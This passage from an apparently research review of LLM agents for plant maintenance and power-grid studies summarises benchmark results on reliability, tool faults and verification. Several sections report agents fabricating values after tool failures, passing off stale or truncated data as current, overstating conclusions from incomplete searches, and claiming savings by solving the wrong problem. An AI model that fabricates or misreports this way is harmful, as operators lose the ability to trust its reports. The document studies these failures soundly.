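The reordering test shows that a model can have stable average accuracy and still be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 answered about 59% of the ten-option questions correctly before the reordering and 60% after it, but it answered only 48% correctly both times, so roughly one in five of its correct answers depended on how the question was laid out.

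The reversed comparisons are the most worrying result. In the chiller example, "more than 5 kilowatts" would become "less than 5 kilowatts", which can be perfectly normal for a machine that is off. A model that evaluates the condition should detect that the alarm no longer makes sense. In a wider test of eight models, none chose "None of the above" more than 24% of the time. The true error rate may be somewhat lower, because some conditions, such as the outdoor temperature, may hardly affect the diagnosis, so reversing them can leave the old answer reasonable. Even so, the models seem to recognise a rule's general form but often miss its meaning.

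Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, helped with equipment the models had not trained on. The researchers trained three small models on questions about air-handling units and tested them on other equipment. Llama 3.1 improved from 44.5% to 61.8% with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Qwen3 improved from 66.9% to 80.3% when trained on written explanations, but got slightly worse with reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 gained only two points on air-handling units, so it may have learned more about how to answer this kind of question than about the machines. The same group of engineers wrote all the rules, so a fine-tuned model may not do as well with another company's rules.

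### Planning work in a building

*OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) tested agents that configure and run a building simulator. In the demonstration, a manager asks what would happen if the building had a more efficient air conditioner and a bigger battery, and then if it were cooled for two hours before peak time. The agents ran three simulations and compared them. The upgrades cut the energy used for heating and cooling by 8.4% but raised the daily bill by 19.5%, because the battery charged on a fixed schedule that did not account for available savings. The agents did what the manager wanted, but nobody had thought to change that schedule.

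The main test had 53 tasks, 25 pairings of a coordinating model with specialist models, and three ways of dividing the work, for 3,975 runs. The models were small or old: GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 and three sizes of Qwen3. With 72 tools available, the coordinator selected 69% of the right tools when it first chose tools by name and then read only the descriptions of those, compared with 22% when it got all the descriptions at once and had to write a full plan.

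Runs tended to succeed or fail completely. Half scored above 70%, 46% scored below 30%, and only 4% fell in between. An early mistake, such as picking the wrong specialist, usually spoiled the rest of the run. GPT-4o mini was much steadier than the others, at 91–95% on both simple and complex tasks. Some failures of the largest local model may have come from overloaded computers that timed out.

Jiang and colleagues found that specialists who departed from the coordinator's plan usually did worse, most often because they skipped a tool. Planning ahead lowered scores in AssetOpsBench, but the tasks are different. An engineer can list the steps for comparing two simulated buildings before seeing any results, while the next step in a diagnosis depends on the last reading.

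The scores also include no penalty for extra tool calls. They measure only how many of the expected tools the agent called, so an agent that did everything right but also changed a set point nobody had mentioned would get full marks.

### Which subtasks look dependable

Scores by subtask are available for two of the weaker models in AssetOpsBench and for GPT-4o with the knowledge graph. The last column uses the more lenient scorer, and its failure-mode score covers some questions that IBM classifies as needing several specialists.

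| Subtask | Granite 3.3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching sensor data | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Matching failure modes | 18 of 22 | 18 of 22 | 37 of 40 |
| Forecasting and anomalies | 19 of 23 | 20 of 23 | 21 of 23 |
| Work orders | 2 of 36 | 7 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Other tasks needing several specialists | – | – | 8 of 20 |

Agents look most dependable at matching symptoms to failure modes, and even a small model does this fairly well. They are less reliable at fetching sensor data than expected for such a simple task, but an engineer can quickly check the result against the data historian. Both tasks are suitable for advisory use. Newer models will probably do better, since the tested models date from 2024 and early 2025.

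Performance on work-order tasks depends heavily on how the agent accesses the records. In AssetOpsBench, the specialist agent writes its own Python code to search them, and the two weaker models nearly always failed. GPT-4o, using database queries, passed 32 of 36. It is a stronger model and was scored more leniently, but the gap is wide enough to be the best evidence for Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's argument.

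On this evidence, agents are not dependable at long, multi-step tasks or at recognising when a question has no good answer. Results also vary with the equipment. In additional tests, IBM's agents were nearly perfect on 42 scenarios from a system already in production, but completed only 4 of 15 on compressor faults in metro trains. An operator therefore has to test an agent on the machines it will look after.

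Simple measures outside the model can partly fix some of these weaknesses. For example, an ordinary program could read the chiller's run-status sensor before any forecast and block the request if the machine had been off.

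## Performance on power-grid studies

In most agents for grid studies, the model plans and explains while a conventional solver does the calculations, as described earlier. *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026), for example, connects agents to PSS/E, a commercial simulator from Siemens, and has them follow workflows based on engineers' expertise. The agent can still choose the wrong study or draw the wrong conclusion from its results.

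### Power flow and contingency analysis

A grid model consists of buses, where lines, generators and customers connect, and branches, which are the lines and transformers between buses. A power-flow program takes what each generator produces and each customer uses, then calculates the voltage at every bus and the flow on every branch. It starts from a guess and corrects it until the power entering each bus equals the power leaving it, at which point the run has converged.

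Contingency analysis simulates equipment failures. The program removes one branch or generator, solves the power flow again, and checks for overloads and voltages outside their limits. Security standards require a grid to survive any single credible outage, which engineers call the N-1 criterion. An N-2 study removes two elements at once, which greatly increases the number of cases. A grid with 246 branches has 30,135 possible pairs of branches.

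Optimal power flow chooses the generator outputs that meet demand at the lowest cost within all operating limits. If no outputs can meet demand within those limits, the case is infeasible, which can mean a blackout.

### One study, step by step

In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, Konjicija and Peleš (2026) asked four models to find the most critical lines on a synthetic 200-bus grid in Illinois. The models had at most 20 rounds to test single-line outages and rank them by cost increase, voltage violation or infeasibility.

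In each round, the model writes a command, such as one that disables a power line. A program checks that the command is valid for the grid, applies it to a copy of the grid file and runs the solver. It then returns a summary, 15 to 30 lines of text, with the cost, the voltages and any violated limits.

An agent that tests line outages one at a time can start from the wrong case. If it tests line B without switching line A back on, it gets the result of a double outage. If the design lets the agent choose its tools, it can also choose the wrong one. A plain power flow shows which lines overload after an outage, while optimal power flow shifts generation to relieve the overloads and calculates the cost.

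Wrong command arguments are harder to catch, because a validity check accepts any command that makes sense for the grid. In Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026), *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, one agent had to test a load of 100 megawatts and 10 megavars, but it left out the megavars in half its attempts. Megavars measure reactive power, which does no useful work but affects voltages. The agents in that study also misread results. Even after a correct run, the advice they added, such as which option was cheapest, did not match the solver's numbers.

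The last type of error is a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. On the 200-bus grid, all four models correctly identified the line from a nuclear plant as the costliest to lose, which raised costs by 21.6%. Two other outages were infeasible. GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all found the same one and missed the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped after seven rounds without finding either, so its "No infeasible case found" was true only of the outages it had tested.

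Konjicija and Peleš suspect that the models did not go far enough down the list of heavily loaded lines. The models also put cost ahead of infeasibility, apparently because the request mentioned cost first. An ordinary loop over all branches would have found both outages. Every model missed a blackout risk, but each ran the study only once, so the results cannot be used to rank them.

### When a converged run answers the wrong question

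Convergence shows that the solver balanced the power in the grid model it received, but not that this was the right model or that the agent set up the problem the user intended.

In another task on the 200-bus grid, the models were asked to cut costs by adjusting generator output, which was already optimal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly reported no saving. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported savings of 36.9% and 34.9% by switching generators off. Choosing which generators run is a different problem, called unit commitment, and switching them off reduces the spare capacity that protects the grid if a generator fails. A test that ranked the models by savings would have put these two wrong answers first.

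A converged result can be hard to interpret. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), from Argonne National Laboratory, reports 100% success for all six models on a standard 118-bus grid. In the paper's logs, the solver converges, but total generation is 374 megawatts short of the 4,242-megawatt load. The agent notes the gap and advises the user to check it, but still reports robust margins against overloads for all 186 outages. The log counts 53 generators, while the paper's list of test grids gives 54, so the gap may only reflect a generator missing from the summary.

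The margins are also doubtful because the busiest line in the base case is at 4% of its limit, which suggests that the limits are unrealistic. Tsybina and colleagues call such standard grids "copperplate" systems because their transmission is practically unlimited. The GridMind paper's results table lists the same five critical elements as the log but gives a maximum overload of 137%. The two results cannot both be right for the same grid with the same limits. Rojas and colleagues classify GridMind's verification as implicit because it has no explicit check that can withhold a doubtful result.

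One remedy is to grade the study as well as the answer. Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, did this for 519 tasks from eight families of benchmarks. In one task, the agent must take a generator out of service, change the demand at eleven buses and adjust several voltage settings, then report the voltage at one bus. Voltages are usually close to their nominal value, so a guess can easily come close. The task therefore counts as a strict pass only if the answer is right and the record of the agent's work shows the required study on the required grid. The overall score is

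E = 0.25 × closeness + 0.25 × accuracy + 0.5 × strict pass rate

so a correct answer from an unverified study earns only half the marks. Grid Studio, the authors' own product, scored 99.9%, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.1 scored 99.4%. The company extended its tools when a benchmark needed a study they did not cover, then ran the affected benchmarks again, which favours its product. GPT-6.1 without tools got only 48% of the answers right, which supports leaving the arithmetic to a solver.

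These tasks specify the study precisely. The near-perfect scores show that current agents can carry out a well-defined study, but an engineer who asks for "the most critical lines" leaves the agent to define much more of the study itself.

### Searching for dangerous double outages

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests a more open-ended search, in which the agent has to find the 20 worst double outages on a 39-bus grid. (Three of the researchers also built the Greek control-room agent.) The grid has 1,035 pairs of branches, but the agent may run the exact calculation on only 80. It has two quick ranking tools for choosing them. One ranks pairs by how heavily loaded the two branches are before the outage, and the other estimates how their power would shift to the remaining lines.

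A hidden evaluator calculates all 1,035 pairs and scores the agent's submitted list. The main score is the share of the true worst 20 pairs that the agent both checked and submitted, so unchecked guesses do not count. The study compared four language models against simple scripts on eight variants of the grid, each with different loads and generation.

| Method | Pairs checked | Worst 20 checked and submitted | Worst pair checked, as share of true worst severity |
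|---|---|---|---|
| Script: check every pair | 1,035 | 100% | 100% |
| Script: rank by loading | 80 | 51.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30.0% | 96.1% |
| Script: mix of three rankings | 80 | 22.5% | 100% |
| Script: rank by estimated shift | 80 | 8.1% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8.1% | 90.3% |
| Script: random pairs | 80 | 7.9% | 93.2% |
| Command-R 35B | 19 | 1.9% | 95.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 28 | 1.3% | 83.0% |
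| Script: rank by number of connections | 80 | 0% | 35.0% |
| Script: submit without checking | 0 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5, the best agent, found far fewer of the dangerous pairs than a script that used one of the agent's own tools. It could have scored 52% by checking the top 80 pairs in the loading ranking. Its scores also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across the variants, compared with 2 for the script. However, the agent had no advance information about which ranking would work, and the more sophisticated ranking did hardly better than chance.

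Qwen3.5 has the same scores as the script that ranks by estimated shift, so it probably checked only the top 80 in that ranking. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but submitted a list in only one of eight runs. The last column is a weak test because even random checks reach 93%.

One script also adjusted the generators and reduced the average severity of the worst 20 pairs by 7.7%. None of the language models attempted this. The pilot uses a simplified calculation that ignores voltage limits, so its severity ranking is not a full security analysis.

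### Broader tests

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers many more types of work, with much smaller problems. Its 41 task families range from fault currents and relay settings to battery schedules and wind forecasts. An ordinary program checks each solution by recalculating the physics, without using the agent's explanation. A solution that breaks a hard limit scores zero, and any other is scored against the best known solution. A generator also creates new cases from a private random seed, so agents cannot have memorised them.

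| Model | Agent program | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 97% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenCode | 95% | 97% |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenCode / Aider | 93% / 85% | – |
| GLM-4.6 | OpenCode / Aider | 78% / 44% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | OpenCode / Aider | 71% / 51% | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | OpenCode / Aider | 66% / 53% | – |

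The program that runs the model can matter as much as the model. GLM-4.6 scored 34 points lower in Aider, a code-editing tool, than in OpenCode. The weaker agents made engineering errors, including a fault current a thousand times too small. Each score comes from a single run, the networks have only a few buses, and the agents did not have to operate professional simulators.

The test also exposed an error in its own evaluator. One case required the agent to locate a broken section of line from fault indicators and customer complaints. All three leading agents gave the same answer, but the evaluator rejected it because its model of the indicators was off by one position. The benchmark's reference solution used the same code, so its answers had always matched the evaluator's. Similarly, an action check that relies on the same evidence as the agent can miss errors in that evidence.

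Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?*, tested LLM agents on the work of market analysts. Their benchmark, EnergyEvals, has 243 tasks on US electricity markets, such as finding average prices, reading connection rules and estimating how much a battery can cost and still earn a 13% return. The agent has to find the data itself, using market databases, tariff records, document search and other tools. Three language models scored each answer against one from experts, and the final score was the median of the three.

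| Model | Accuracy | Approach (1–5) | No useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 3.74 | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 3.69 | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 3.94 | 2.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49% | 3.70 | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 44% | 3.74 | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43% | 3.42 | 20.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38% | 3.39 | 7.5% |

GPT-5.2 almost always returned an answer but was only 57% accurate, so nearly all its lost marks came from answers that looked complete. Akinpelu and colleagues conclude that agents are better at planning an analysis than at carrying it out. However, they convert approach scores to percentages by dividing by 5, which exaggerates the gap because the lowest possible score is 1. If a score of 1 counts as 0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 69% for approach, slightly above its 62% accuracy. The gap is still wide for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gets 74% for approach and 56%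 for accuracy.

On 30 of the harder tasks, removing some of the specialised tools reduced accuracy for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 54% to 33%, and GPT-5.2 from 48% to 25%.

Scores on EnergyEvals are much lower than on Trashchenkov's benchmark, probably in part because his task files contain all the inputs. The models in EnergyEvals also ran at low reasoning effort to save money, and newer models at higher settings may do better.

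### From 100 to 100,000 buses

Most published tests use small grids. Tsybina and colleagues planned 480 runs of an early version of AgentiGrid, the agent from the 200-bus study, with ten runs for each combination of two models, six difficulty levels and four grid sizes. They built the larger grids from copies of a 100-bus block with realistic limits on lines and generators.

At the two easiest levels, the agent had to find every bus that could take a new load and check whether a new generator at each bus could supply enough reactive power. On 100 and 1,000 buses, GPT-5.4 succeeded in all its attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts at each size and failed in the cases with the missing megavars. Neither model returned any results on 10,000 or 100,000 buses.

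The cause was mostly the software around the model. For each bus it tested, the program copied the whole grid and searched it item by item, so the work grew roughly with the square of the grid's size. It also listed every grid element in the prompt, which made the prompt too long for the model to take in. A later version fixes both problems and handles the two easiest levels on 10,000 buses, but it runs out of memory at 100,000.

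Another software fault affected the small grids. DeepSeek first left out the reactive load, then requested a corrected run that included it. The program stored results under a label that did not include reactive load, so it treated the new request as a repeat and returned the old numbers.

Runs at the four harder levels failed even on small grids. At the third level, which covers single outages near a new load, GPT-5.4 used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens exploring the grid and working out what counted as a contingency, but never sent one to the solver.

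A high score on a small grid is therefore poor evidence that an agent will perform well on a large one. Scores were identical at 100 and 1,000 buses but collapsed at 10,000. A small grid fits in the prompt, and slow code can go unnoticed on it. If the grid is also a copperplate system, the agent never has to deal with congestion.

Agents can still complete tasks on large grids, however. The tests by Huang and colleagues include 109 tasks on networks with more than 2,000 buses, the largest with 9,241. Grid Studio passed 108 of them, Codex 90 and Claude Code 74. These agents work on the network with tools or code, so the whole grid does not have to fit in a prompt. Claude Code had only general mathematics libraries. It passed 106 in a setup called Power-Agent, which added a tested power-flow library and written instructions for common studies. Real planning models can be larger, with tens of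 thousands of buses, and a connection study requires many such tasks in sequence.

### Free-running agents and prescribed workflows

A free-running agent chooses every tool call itself. It can handle unforeseen requests, but it can also skip a necessary step. *PowerDAG* (Badmus and Pandey, 2026) gives the example of an agent that calls the power-flow solver without first updating the network. The solver reports success, but the result is for the old network.

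PowerDAG restricts the agent's choices without fixing the whole workflow in advance. Before the agent starts, it receives examples of how experts handled similar requests, with every tool call in order. An ordinary program, called the supervisor, checks each call the agent proposes against a list of prerequisites. For instance, a voltage check requires a solved power flow. If a prerequisite has not run, the supervisor blocks the call and reports the missing step to the agent. PowerChain, an earlier system from the same group, uses expert examples but no supervisor.

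The PowerDAG study tested six agent designs with ten models on 150 requests about four real distribution grids in Vermont, giving the agents 108 tools. PowerDAG succeeded on 98.0% of requests with GPT-5.5, 92.7% with Qwen3.6-27B and 73.3% with GPT-4o mini. It beat the free-running designs by 6 to 50 percentage points. Its lead over the best alternative for each model was 2 to 21 points, with a variant of PowerChain among the alternatives. Very small models remained unusable, with Llama 3.2 3B succeeding on 12.7% of requests.

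The supervisor intervened at least once in 79% of PowerDAG's runs, so agents often propose steps in the wrong order even when given examples. The extra text raises average use to 113,000 tokens per run, compared with 79,000 to 85,000 for free-running agents. With GPT-5.5, however, successful runs used fewer tokens than without the examples because the agent needed fewer steps.

The main drawback is reduced flexibility. Experts have to write the examples and approve the rules, and the supervisor allows any tool that has no rule. The test requests all came from the same ten task families as the examples, so the 98% may not hold for an unfamiliar kind of study. The score also compares only the agent's tool calls with an expert's, so it does not measure whether the agent explained the result correctly.

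A fully fixed script is the most repeatable option and may well be the best one for a routine outage screen, as the loading script's results on the 39-bus grid showed. But someone has to write a new script for each new type of question.

As published, PowerDAG's rules check only whether a prerequisite tool has run at some point in the session. An agent could therefore solve the power flow, change a load and then read the old voltages without the supervisor blocking it. A stricter rule would require the agent to solve the power flow again after every change to the grid.

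## Tool failures and false results

An agent that changes a load and then reads the old voltages gets no error message. The query works and returns reasonable-looking numbers, but they describe the grid before the change. Agents handle this kind of failure much worse than failures that return an explicit error.

### Loud and quiet faults

A loud fault returns an explicit error, such as the timeout a maintenance agent gets when it queries a data historian for a bearing's current temperature and the historian is too overloaded to respond in time. A quiet fault returns a result that is plausible but wrong. For example, if the program that feeds the historian stopped a week ago, the same query may return last week's temperature.

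| Failure | Industrial example | Loud or quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The historian doesn't answer within 30 seconds | Loud |
| Missing tool | A vendor retires the service that reads smart meters | Loud |
| Renamed field | An update changes "temp" to "temperature" | Either |
| Stale value | The historian returns last week's temperature | Quiet |
| Truncated result | A request for a year of alarms returns the first 1,000 | Usually quiet |
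| Corrupted result | A reading of 60 °C arrives as 140 because of a unit error | Usually quiet |

When a field is renamed, some software rejects the old name and some ignores it. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent slightly wrong filter names to 15 public research databases. Ten of them ignored at least one wrong name and returned the count for all records, which was up to 691 times too large. A data historian that works the same way could return the alarm count for a whole site when the agent asked about one chiller.

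Bug reports give a rough idea of how common each kind of fault is. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) sorts failure reports from 1,774 open-source projects that connect agents to tools. About 71% of the failures were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were late or missing responses. Faults that produce no explicit error are probably more common than these figures suggest, since people can only report the faults they notice.

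### How often agents notice

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials on 24 tasks in simulated software, such as a file system, a travel booking service and a vehicle's controls. The trials used six models, with one standard model and one reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it answers, from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

A fifth of the trials had no fault. The others had a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter that caused an error, or a corrupted value. To corrupt a value, the test program shifted a number by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Each fault occurred once, partway through the task. A separate language model then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

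| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed a problem in 91.3% of trials with the three loud faults, which produce an error message. The rates were almost identical for all three, although each requires a different response, so the agents seem to react mainly to the error message. They missed about four in ten corrupted values, even though most of the changes were large.

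Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked correctly (first row), so some of the detections counted in the 58.8% may be luck. Suppose that 1% of a plant's tool results are wrong and that these rates apply. In 10,000 results, the agent would flag about 59 of the 100 wrong ones and about 2,650 of the 9,900 correct ones. That is about 45 false alarms for each real one, too many for an operator to use the agent's doubts as an alarm.

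The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the standard ones, although they changed their next action more often. Kraishan also told one pair of models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, but their detection of corrupted values stayed at about 60%. All of these figures are subject to error by the judge, which agreed with a human well but far from perfectly (a kappa of 0.69). Agents that noticed a fault without mentioning it also counted as having missed it.

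### Why recovery needs a baseline

The last column of the table shows how often the agent left the software in exactly the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. After a timeout, it did so in 59.6% of trials. Taken alone, this suggests that a single timeout ruins about 40% of runs.

Two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the timeout lowered the match rate by about four percentage points, which is within the normal variation between runs. Only the missing tool had a clear effect, lowering the rate by 23 points. The baseline varies widely by model, from 84.4% for the standard version of Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.7% for three of the others. A tester who compares a faulted run with a single clean run will blame the fault for differences that would have appeared anyway.

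The 60.4% for corrupted values is less reassuring than it looks because it mostly reflects how the test worked. The corruption changed what the agent read but not the software, so an agent could repeat a wrong temperature to the user and still leave the software in the right state. In a plant, an advisory agent's only output is its report to the user, and comparing final states doesn't detect errors in that report.

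### Fabrication after a fault

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded what agents told the user on 30 tasks with known answers. The agents worked with a real file system, real databases and a local web server. The researchers used nine types of fault, some that cleared on a retry and some that never cleared. They sorted the results into correct answers, honest failures (the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result) and fabrications (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact).

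| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 got nearly as many answers right as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated answers more than three times as often. This difference matters more to operators than the success rate, because they know to have someone check the machine when an agent reports a failure, but not when it fabricates an answer.

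The type of fault had an even larger effect than the model. When the system denied permission to read a file, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and acknowledged the failure in 78.1%. When the fault was set to truncate a tool's result, they fabricated in 38.3%. The rate on data that was actually truncated is probably higher, because in 84 of the runs the fault left the tool's output unchanged.

In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. "Fabrication" is a strong word for this, since the agent correctly added the rows it had. Inventing a value after a refused request is a different failure and may need a different remedy.

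In the mechanism that Kaynar and colleagues call "silent ingestion", the agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees it and bases its answer on that data. When a tool returned truncated or malformed results, agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 91% of runs. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7% of runs and usually admitted failure.

To test the explanation, the researchers kept the tasks and the position of the fault the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result and 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. This is good evidence that plausible content causes much of the fabrication.

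Tool failures do not explain all fabrication. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of failed agent runs, found that fabrication was the main fault in 26% of cases, yet almost none of the failures began in the agent's environment. Kaynar and colleagues report results only for runs with a planned fault, so their fabrication rates include some cases that would have happened even with working tools.

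### Does a second model help?

The same researchers had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supervise the agent. After an error appeared, Sonnet read the agent's steps and could send corrections. Ordinary code then checked the final answer by looking for its figures in the tool results and recalculating totals and averages. With both in place, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

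The supervision helped least with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs of this type, the supervising model never acted because no error appeared. The code also helped little, because a total computed from half the rows is consistent with those rows. In an earlier version, the supervising model was only asked whether an answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones, little better than chance.

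Telling agents never to invent a value also reduced fabrication after explicit errors but not after truncated results. Having agents write out their reasoning did help with truncated results, where fabrication rose from 38% to 52% without it. This does not necessarily conflict with Kraishan's finding about reasoning models, because he compared different models, and the standard ones could also write down their thoughts between calls.

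### Retries and stale data

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) introduces a program for testing remedies for faulty tool responses. It records an agent's normal run, replays it with one tool response changed, then repeats the same fault with a remedy in place. The test covers 12 types of fault, including security attacks, with ten scenarios for each. Five agents passed between 77 and 105 of the 120 scenarios. On average, they passed 8.6 to 10 of the ten scenarios for each type of obvious fault, but only 5.0 for stale data and 4.2 for empty results.

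The researchers tried the remedies on the weakest agent, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Fault | No remedy | Retry | Format handling | All remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 of 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Server error | 5 of 10 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Stale data | 4 of 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Empty result | 1 of 10 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Retrying resolved every timeout because only one response in the test was faulty, so the second call always reached a working tool. A data historian that is down for the afternoon will time out again. In the bug reports that Iannillo and colleagues collected, 91% of the failures lasted until somebody fixed the cause, although bug reports overrepresent lasting faults because short ones are hard to reproduce.

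With stale data, the success rate stayed at three or four scenarios in ten under every remedy. A retry returns the same old value, and a format check does not catch it because the value is correctly formatted. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three of the five agents presented it as the latest figure, although the tool's response included the year. Mazumder and Lia suggest checking timestamps but did not test this, so their results show only that remedies for other faults do not fix stale data. Small differences also mean little with ten scenarios per fault. The same agent passed eight server-error scenarios in the main test and five when they reran it without a remedy.

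### Why other tests found agents nearly immune to faults

These results seem to contradict the Princeton study, in which 12 of 15 models kept at least 95% of their normal success rate when tools failed. One reason could be that Kraishan, Kaynar and their co-workers mostly used small or older models, while the Princeton team included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

But GPT-5.5 did badly in another test. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine recent models 400 tasks and planted faults at chosen steps. GPT-5.5 completed 70% of the tasks when the tools worked and 31% when there were faults. By the Princeton formula, that is a fault score of 0.45, compared with 1.00 on the Princeton airline tasks. So differences between the tests must account for most of the gap in scores.

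The faults that Zhu and colleagues planted were either loud or quiet, and either cleared on a retry or lasted. These are the average recovery rates over the nine models, with a prompt that warned them about tool failures:

| | Clears on a retry | Lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Loud fault | 81% | 38% |
| Quiet fault | 28% | 18% |

A lasting fault counted as recovered if the agent found another route or, where none existed, stopped sensibly. Nearly all the Princeton faults belong in the top left cell, which agents handle easily, and the test program dealt with most of them before the agent saw anything. When Iannillo and colleagues injected mostly lasting faults, in the proportions they had found in bug reports, average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Some of that loss was unavoidable, since no agent can get data from a service that is permanently down. Their model with 120 billion parameters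 kept no more of its normal score than their model with 20 billion.

The Princeton score counts only successes, so it treats a failure the agent reports the same as a false answer it presents with confidence. An agent could keep the same score while its failures became much more dangerous.

Warnings in the prompt had mixed results. On tasks with short quiet faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 6% under the standard prompt and 28% under a prompt that included a warning and described ways to recover. This was still far below the 77% it completed when the tools worked. The recovery advice may be why this prompt worked better than the single-line warning in Kraishan's test.

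### Would the rates be the same in a plant?

These are all tests of general software, and none used data from a real plant. The percentages would apply to plants only if agents recognised wrong plant data about as easily as the wrong data in the tests, and there are reasons to expect otherwise.

Errors in industrial data can be dangerous even when they are much smaller than the ones Kraishan tested, which shifted numbers by at least 20%. In the solar example, an error of 0.6% in the starting voltage was enough to cause an unsafe release. Models may also lack the background knowledge needed to spot a false reading. A model's training data may show that India has far more than 1.21 billion people, but it won't include this morning's oil pressure in Chiller 9. The numerical format of sensor data may add to the problem. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026), numerical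 sensor readings had almost no influence on the models' decisions, even when the readings were correct and unambiguous.

All three reasons suggest that agents would miss more quiet faults in a plant than in these tests. The studies measure what happens after a fault, but not how often faults occur on a particular site. If one query in 500 returns truncated data and the agent fabricates in 38% of those cases, the operator gets a false result about once in 1,300 queries. At 20 queries per task, that affects about 1.5% of tasks. An operator needs to measure both the fault rate and the fabrication rate on its own systems.

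### Checking the data before the agent uses it

Unlike the data in most software, plant data has to obey known limits and physical laws, so an ordinary program can check much of it before it reaches the model.

A program can guard against stale data by comparing each measurement's timestamp with the clock and rejecting anything too old. If SCADA polls a sensor every 5 seconds, a limit of 15 seconds would allow for two missed polls. In an experiment described in *Data Facts* (2026), an age limit cut wrong decisions due to stale data from 37.6% to 8.8%. The remaining errors came from values that had changed within the allowed age. The result was the same for limits of 60, 300 and 600 seconds. This would be surprising in a plant, because a longer limit leaves more time for a value to change. The limit can be much longer for the temperature of a slowly warming tank than for the voltage near a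 solar plant on a cloudy day.

A sensor reading's timestamp must record when the sensor took the measurement. If a gateway instead stamps each value when forwarding it, a temperature from last week can arrive with today's date. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), researchers could not confidently tell stale answers from wrong ones for three of four AI search services because nothing showed when the service had fetched the page. Stored settings need a version as well as a time. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) gives the example of an agent that diagnoses an industrial motor drive using settings saved before a firmware update. An operator accepts the agent's advice, and the log doesn't record which version of the settings it was based on.

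**Range checks** reject values that are physically impossible or far outside normal operation, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity. Related checks flag values that change too fast or stay exactly constant for too long. These checks take little compute and catch many unit errors, but they miss outdated readings that fall within the normal range, such as a temperature from last week.

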